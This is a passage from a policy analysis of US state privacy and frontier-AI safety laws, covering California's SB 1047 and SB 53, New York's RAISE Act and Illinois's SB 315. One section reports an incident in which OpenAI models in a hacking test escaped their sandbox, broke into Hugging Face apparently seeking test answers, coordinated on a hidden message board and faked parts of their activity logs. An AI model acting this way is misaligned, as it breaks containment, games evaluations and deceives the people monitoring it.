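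At the June hearing, Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida, who chairs the subcommittee, said that Americans' protection now depends "entirely on which state they're in". His complaint is fair for the 27 states without a general privacy law, whose residents would gain rights under the bill. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that Marylanders would lose their ban on selling sensitive data, and that Californians could no longer delete their records from all data brokers in one step. Two Republicans also had doubts, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to ask before sharing anyone's data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted to clicking "yes" on privacy policies without reading them.

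Ashli Watts, president of the Kentucky chamber, testified in favor of the federal bill, saying "The model is proven," according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Westerfield had named her chamber as an opponent of the stronger Kentucky bill. Companies and business groups helped spread a light model through the states, and the number of states that have adopted it is now an argument for making it a national ceiling.

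Fitzgerald argued that weak rules with broad preemption would be worse than no federal law. She listed eight federal privacy laws that serve as floors, including those on video rentals, drivers' records and credit reports (although the credit reporting law overrides state law on some points). Fitzgerald said these laws have not produced a wave of conflicting state laws, which suggests that a strong federal floor would not either. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of those laws cover narrow subjects that state legislators rarely think about.

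Some groups still ask states to wait. Citizens Against Government Waste's *House of Representatives Considers Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation* (2026) includes the line "States Should Let Congress Take the Lead on Consumer Privacy Laws". But a state that had waited since 2018 would still have no general privacy law, federal or state.

In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs IAPP's Washington office, told Quinlan that the chance of a federal law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small", with no bipartisan bill gaining momentum. The SECURE Data Act will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, two days after the Oklahoma and Louisiana laws take effect.

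## California's frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2026

California has the country's most professional legislature and most of the leading AI companies, so it had less reason than other states to wait for Congress. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, after members of Congress from his own party had urged him to. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less of companies. It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

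### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year.

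The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to cause mass casualties. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, if these caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

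Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

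The bill would also have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations.

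Opponents called the shutdown requirement a kill switch. In the final text, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The definition did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran on their own machines. A business that used the model through the developer's servers could still have lost service. The bill required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

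Liability depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Courts could consider the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages and ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

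The bill already required California's audit rules and safety guidance to be at least consistent with guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST, the federal standards agency.

### The requests to leave it to Congress

Before a May hearing, the software trade group SIIA (2024) published a coalition letter in which business groups said AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". The state Senate still passed the bill 32 to 1, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024).

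Representative Zoe Lofgren of California was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which handles AI. In a letter to Wiener dated August 7, 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the standard tests the bill relied on did not exist. She also feared that companies would stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, if they could be liable for what others did with them. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, but did not ask it to wait for Congress.

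On August 15, she and seven other California Democrats in the House sent Newsom similar objections, including that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms such as deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it.

Four days later Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, added in a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly that on the subjects in SB 1047 "state legislative bodies should defer to the federal legislative efforts" (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They pointed out that this was an exception to their usual view, since they had defended California's privacy laws and its clean air exemption against federal preemption. They argued that only the federal government could negotiate international rules on AI, and that a model released openly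 in another state would reach Californians over the internet anyway. They wanted federal controls on the physical materials needed to make weapons.

The request was unusually explicit, but the federal efforts Lofgren and Eshoo listed to support it were thin: research programs, a risk management framework from NIST, fifteen hearings and a House task force. They wrote that Congress and federal agencies were "contemplating" more rules.

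OpenAI (2024) made the same case in an August 21 letter to Wiener, saying that rules for frontier models should be federal because these models affect national security and competition with China. It warned that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It said states could still address bias in hiring, deepfakes, and infrastructure such as data centers.

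OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported. As it described them, one gave the AI Safety Institute legal backing, another widened access to research computing, and the third funded AI education. None imposed safety duties on developers. The company also compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which it said the federal government mainly regulates. But Congress had canceled the federal internet privacy rules in 2017 and left the subject to the states.

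On September 6 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and thirteen other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that AI safety raised "global issues warranting federal solutions" and that the federal government was already acting on it, unlike on privacy or social media. But they sought a different state rule as much as a federal one, saying they would support a California executive order or a bill the next year, perhaps based on the AI Safety Institute's new standards.

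Companies used federal lawmakers' opposition to support their own arguments. OpenAI quoted Lofgren's August 7 letter at length, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited it in its own letter to Newsom.

Other opponents criticized the bill itself. Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, and Meta said the bill would deter innovation, Local News Matters reported. A legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which develops the open-source browser Firefox, told Roll Call that he opposed the bill but thought California could lead on AI regulation.

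### Anthropic and the bill's sponsors

Anthropic, a San Francisco developer that competes with OpenAI, wrote to Newsom on the same day as OpenAI's letter. Anthropic (2024) had earlier asked for amendments and got many of them. It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It still worried about mandatory audits under rules that a state agency would write, court orders before any harm had occurred, and short deadlines for reporting incidents.

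Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks. But it feared that "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time", because it expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years. It suggested that California draw on federal expertise by using the AI Safety Institute's guidance in state rules.

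Anthropic and Lofgren both thought the science was too immature for detailed technical rules. Lofgren concluded that the legislature should wait, while Anthropic argued that companies would develop the science faster if the law made them write safety plans and tied their liability to the quality of those plans. SB 1047 mostly took this approach, since it would have required each company to write its own protocol.

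Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Wiener cited congressional inaction as a reason for the state to act, as supporters of Oklahoma's privacy bill had. After the veto, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he blamed "Congress's continuing paralysis" for the lack of binding rules.

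### The veto message

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large models.

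Governor Gavin Newsom disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public.

Newsom's veto is therefore a poor example of deferral to the federal government, although several of the people who had asked for it wanted him to defer. The only hint of waiting for federal action in his veto message is a reference to the AI Safety Institute, whose forthcoming guidance he gave as an example of the evidence that should inform a law. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and said the issue "should be handled at the federal level", a reason Newsom had not adopted.

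Newsom may have had reasons he did not give. He mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Lofgren and OpenAI had both warned that developers might leave. Wiener complained that Newsom, in his message, faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to members of California's congressional delegation who had sought the veto, asking them to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). Two years later the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

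### From the expert report to SB 53

In 2024 Newsom convened a group of AI experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise the state. Its report recommended an approach that Senator Scott Wiener's office summed up as "trust, but verify". In July 2025 Wiener used the recommendations to expand SB 53, which he had introduced that January, into a set of disclosure rules for the largest developers (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) agreed that the final law adopted key elements of the report.

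The report's influence also shows in the findings at the start of SB 53, where the legislature endorses public information about safety practices, whistleblower protections, and incident reporting as ways to gather evidence about AI. Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence, and SB 53 mainly sets up ways to collect it.

The bill changed again in its last weeks. An earlier version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final version lowered the casualty threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is stricter on companies. Other changes favored companies. Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that industry lobbying weakened the bill, and in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that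 late amendments narrowed the group of employees with whistleblower protections.

The Senate gave SB 53 final approval on September 13, 2025, by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). When Newsom signed the bill, he defended a state law "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", much as he had in the veto message.

### The two texts compared

SB 53, reproduced in full in the AGORA archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), keeps SB 1047's main idea that each company writes its own safety plan, but drops most of the ways to enforce those plans.

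| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 1, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning |
| Companies covered | Any developer of a covered model | Any developer of a covered model, but the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care; redacted copy published | Company decides the content, publishes it and must follow it |
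| Ban on release | If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required; the plan must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
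| Whistleblowers | Employees, and some contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 added a requirement that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally. It also bars developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a whistleblower shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing regardless. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees whom the new provision does not cover.

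A maximum fine is small for the companies subject to it, equal to 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. Developers below that threshold must also publish basic information about their models and report incidents, but the Act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

The comparison casts doubt on Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, adds a revenue test that narrows its coverage, and, like SB 1047, ignores whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. If the size threshold had been the decisive problem, he would have had reason to veto SB 53 as well. SB 53 dropped the requirements that companies had fought hardest, which were the shutdown capability, the audits and the liability. The expert group may have changed his mind about thresholds, and SB 53 does tell the state's Department of Technology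 to recommend updates to them each year.

### How the federal-equivalence clause works

SB 53 lets federal rules substitute for state ones only in incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.

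A developer that wants to use the federal rule must then declare its intent to do so to the office. After that, it complies with California's incident reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates California law. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration. The office must cancel the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

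The clause covers nothing else. Even if the office designated a federal rule, California law would still require a developer to publish and follow its safety framework, issue a report with each new model, submit its summaries of internal risks, avoid misleading statements and protect whistleblowers. The office is also not required to designate any federal rule.

Two details matter for anyone who copies the clause. A guidance document qualifies, so a developer could make voluntary federal advice binding on itself by choosing to follow it. The federal rule also does not have to require reports to California, so the state could lose the information that SB 53 was written to collect. The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the federal government, but the clause does not require federal agencies to send reports to California.

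Under a separate sentence, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. That sentence only restates the Constitution, and SB 1047 had the same one. Federal drafts that would override SB 53 would do so even without it. SB 53 also displaces local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, much as many companies want Congress to displace state rules.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

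In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters turned off, inside an isolated system. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected that system to the outside and used it to reach the internet. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to the test.

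At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
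- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception don't count.

Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so the first three clearly did not apply. It is less clear whether the fourth did. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reported that it did. Later in August, the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents had found a secret message board, some 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks like deception to avoid monitoring. Whether it "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe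 is debatable, and the law leaves the developer to decide before anyone else knows about the incident.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and its text partly supports him. The bill counted a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of technical controls, as a reportable incident even if no one was hurt. But the event had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed that too.

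SB 1047's audits might have made more difference. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR and Redwood access but limited their review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The bill would have given auditors access to unredacted documents and required them to assess the company's internal controls. A yearly audit could still have come too late to stop this attack, and the state's audit rules were not due until 2027.

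Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored both bills, told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have helped prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have advanced the state's AI policy by about two years. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another of the eight who had written to Newsom, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thinks federal regulation is better and wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the hack. Most of the other signers declined to comment or did not reply.

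Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". However, the law's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers subject to the Act. The law's definition of a critical safety incident let the hack go unreported, and the legislature would have to take up that definition separately.

### Alleged breaches and enforcement

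The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said those safeguards appeared to be missing.

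OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute shows a weakness in a law that holds companies to their own promises. A company can write its framework loosely and then argue about what it meant. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law set a low minimum, since companies had only to adopt a plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

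Only Attorney General Rob Bonta's office can seek the civil penalties in SB 53, and it has been adding capacity. In February Bonta told Reuters that the office was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). In August he opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That day he also said he was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, in *Rob Bonta*).

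SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and requires the developer to follow it. If OpenAI fell short of its published commitments, that would be a violation even though the emergency office did not consider the hack reportable, so a case against the company would not have to depend on the missing incident report.

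OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and warned Newsom that small companies could not afford rules meant for large ones. On August 21, 2026, exactly two years after its letter against SB 1047, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) also reported the change in position.

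Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had come at "great cost". The company, which had told California in 2024 to leave frontier models to the federal government, was now asking the state for tougher rules on them.

Legislators have little evidence of how the law is working. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing. Further incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and another at OpenAI, also fell outside the law, according to Mission Local. In September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois frontier laws called on the companies to reach an independently verified agreement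 to slow development until safety research catches up (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

The incident reports that companies file are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual summary of them with anonymous, combined figures, and the attorney general must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the AI law's definitions are due by the same date.

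## New York's RAISE Act and the frontier bills in other states

California's SB 53 became the model for laws in two other large states. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill while Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then had most of the bill replaced with California's wording. Illinois adopted the same text in 2026 and added a requirement for independent audits.

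### The bill that passed in June 2025

Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The state Senate passed it on June 12, 2025, by a near-unanimous vote, IAPP reported. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on the computing for training. It defined a frontier model much as SB 1047 did, but also included cheaper models made by knowledge distillation, the training of a small model with the help of a larger one.

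Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to write a safety protocol describing "reasonable protections" against critical harm and publish a redacted copy. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

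Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. An incident could be the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting without a user's request. The event had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt.

An earlier draft also required yearly independent audits, but the version that passed did not. Some later accounts, including the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describe audits as part of the version that passed.

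### Why the sponsors did not wait

Both sponsors accepted the main premise of the case for deferral, that a federal law would be better. Bores said in WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025) that AI policy should in many ways be federal, "but the feds are taking their time". In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* quoted him as saying that "the optimal version is one that exists". Gounardes told the same publication that Congress seemed unable to legislate "its way out of a paper bag".

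Bores also thought Washington's voluntary approach had failed. AI companies had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, but he said they were still skipping safety checks and releasing models without public safety reports.

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, made the clearest request to leave the matter to Congress. Its letter, *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (Hedger, 2025), asked Hochul to reject the bill and "instead encourage" a federal approach. Most of the letter was about liability for what users do with a model, the vagueness of words like "reasonable", and whether forcing companies to describe possible harms violates the First Amendment.

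Congress had no bill of the kind NetChoice advised the New York legislature to wait for. The House had just passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation without adding federal safety rules, and Hochul had written to Senate leaders to oppose the moratorium.

Other opponents wanted a different kind of rule:

- Several trade groups and think tanks, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, called an earlier draft "premature" and complained that it would make New York a "de facto national regulator". They preferred rules aimed at specific misuses of AI.
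- Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, told WRVO that it did not oppose state regulation but would prefer a national standard. It also wanted rules for particular uses, such as health care decisions.
- Jack Clark of Anthropic had "some concerns" about broad or unclear definitions and the risk to smaller companies, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in the state in 2025. Transformer found that it also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Gounardes said he had not seen lobbying this intense since his social media bill two years earlier.

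### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors can bargain over a bill after it passes. The governor agrees to sign it if lawmakers promise to pass specified changes, called chapter amendments, early in the next session. The RAISE Act did not reach Hochul until December, and she had until December 20 to decide.

Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's entire text with SB 53, almost word for word, according to Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an…*. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield (2025), *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources suspected instead that she had been scared by a new attack ad against Bores, who was running for Congress. The ad came from a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's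 president. Hochul's spokesperson denied that campaign money had any influence. Bores had also recently raised $250,000 for Hochul at a fundraiser.

The sponsors won some provisions back. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026. The enacted text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the June version and replaces it with a new article.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
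|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Ban on release | If the model creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Safety plan | Must describe reasonable protections | Must describe how the developer "approaches" risks | Must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them |
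| Reportable incidents | Include failures that only raise the risk of harm | Mostly those that cause harm | Same as California |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Agency may add reporting rules | No | No | Yes |

The amendments also delayed the law's start from March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, to January 1, 2027. The June version would already have been in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and its wider definition of an incident might have covered the break-in, as SB 1047's might have. The amended law uses the California definition that let the break-in go unreported.

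Hochul weakened and delayed the bill, but she was not waiting for Congress. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, she presented the law as a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states "as the federal government lags behind".

### Similar rules without a federal law

New York and California have nearly the same rule because one copied the other. Copying works particularly well for frontier models because a company that trains one usually sells it nationwide. If California makes the company publish a safety framework, a second state that requires the same document adds little work. The company then has less reason to fight the second law, and the second legislature can borrow definitions the company's lawyers already know. Once two or three large states have the rule, it covers every leading developer that does business there, even if other states don't adopt it.

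On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025) wrote in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* that New York and California could create a "de facto national standard". Much of the RAISE Act is identical to SB 53, including the legislative findings, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*. They concluded that, at least for frontier AI, the feared flood of conflicting state laws had not arrived.

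Copying satisfied some people who had complained about a patchwork of state laws. Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). The American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments in its *Statement on RAISE Act* but still wanted a federal framework.

State privacy laws also spread by copying, but each copy gives residents rights they did not have before. Lapowsky points out that California's SB 53 puts duties on the developers themselves, so repeating it in New York is largely redundant. The main gain is a second attorney general who can punish violations. That helps if California's is slow to act, but it is much less than New York's legislature had voted for.

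One weakness of the method is that the two states settled on the weaker text. New York gave up the ban on releasing dangerous models, the wider definition of an incident and most of the fines. Bores argued in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) that the final law proved SB 53 was "merely a first step". The 72-hour deadline supports his claim, but most of the other provisions in the table do not.

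Copying also spreads mistakes. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident is now in the laws of three states, and Illinois enacted it in the same month that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The revenue test excludes companies that spend heavily on training but sell little, and Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, as a likely example. Without the distillation clause, the laws may also fail to cover a foreign developer that builds a capable model cheaply from someone else's.

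Unlike California's law, New York's has no whistleblower section for AI companies, although the state's general protections may apply. It also requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and to pay the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and California's agency has no comparable power, so the two laws may diverge further after January 1, 2027. Companies can manage differences of degree, for example by reporting every incident to both states within 72 hours. If one state forbade what another required, a federal law or a court would have to resolve the conflict.

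New York improved one of the provisions it copied from California, the federal-equivalence clause, by requiring developers who use it to send the state a copy of each federal incident report.

Adopting the same text doesn't guarantee that states can enforce it well, either. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither law explains how officials should analyze the incident reports and risk summaries they receive.

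### Illinois adds audits

By February 2026, legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced transparency bills that overlapped with SB 53, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer. Illinois became the third state to enact such a bill, after OpenAI and Anthropic initially backed competing bills there.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in Illinois. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, so long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to follow European Union safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI argued that state laws were useful if they led toward "harmonization with federal systems", PPC Land reported. Anthropic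 opposed the bill and supported SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on liability.

Both companies hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and took part in closed-door negotiations, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). The negotiations produced SB 315, sponsored by State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who had earlier carried the Senate version of a child-safety bill that Anthropic supported. SB 315 uses the same thresholds and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as the other two states, along with New York's 72-hour deadline and fines.

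The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, can have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid according to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. AI companies fought mandatory audits in California's SB 1047 in 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill.

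The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, 2026. The House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers don't have to publish safety frameworks until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

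The audits drew most of the opposition. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that Jeremy Kudon, the American Innovators Network's executive director, called them an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. But the audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which few startups have. Kudon also complained that audits broke the principle of "three states all following the same framework". His group had fought New York's bill as part of a patchwork but was now defending the copied text as the standard.

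TechNet, another industry group, objected to requiring audits without "established national standards" or audit certifications. This objection, which concerned one provision, was the closest anyone in the reported testimony came to asking Illinois to wait. OpenAI told Moore that the country should ultimately have national standards, but that "in the absence of federal action" the three states were creating "a de facto nationwide approach". In 2024, OpenAI had cited its preference for federal rules as a reason for California not to act.

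Lawmakers said they went ahead because the federal government had not acted. At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

Illinois also wrote the most demanding federal-equivalence clause of the three. The state would accept a federal rule in place of the whole Act, not just its incident reporting, but only if it required independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's own. If Congress enacted a national version of SB 53 without audits and did not preempt state law, the largest developers would still have to hire an auditor for Illinois.

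## Colorado's AI Act and the similar bills in Virginia and Connecticut

The frontier laws apply to the few companies that train the largest AI models. Another group of state bills covers the many businesses that use software to help decide whom to hire, house, insure or lend to. Colorado passed one in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Connecticut's governor stopped one in 2024 by threatening a veto.

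### A shared design

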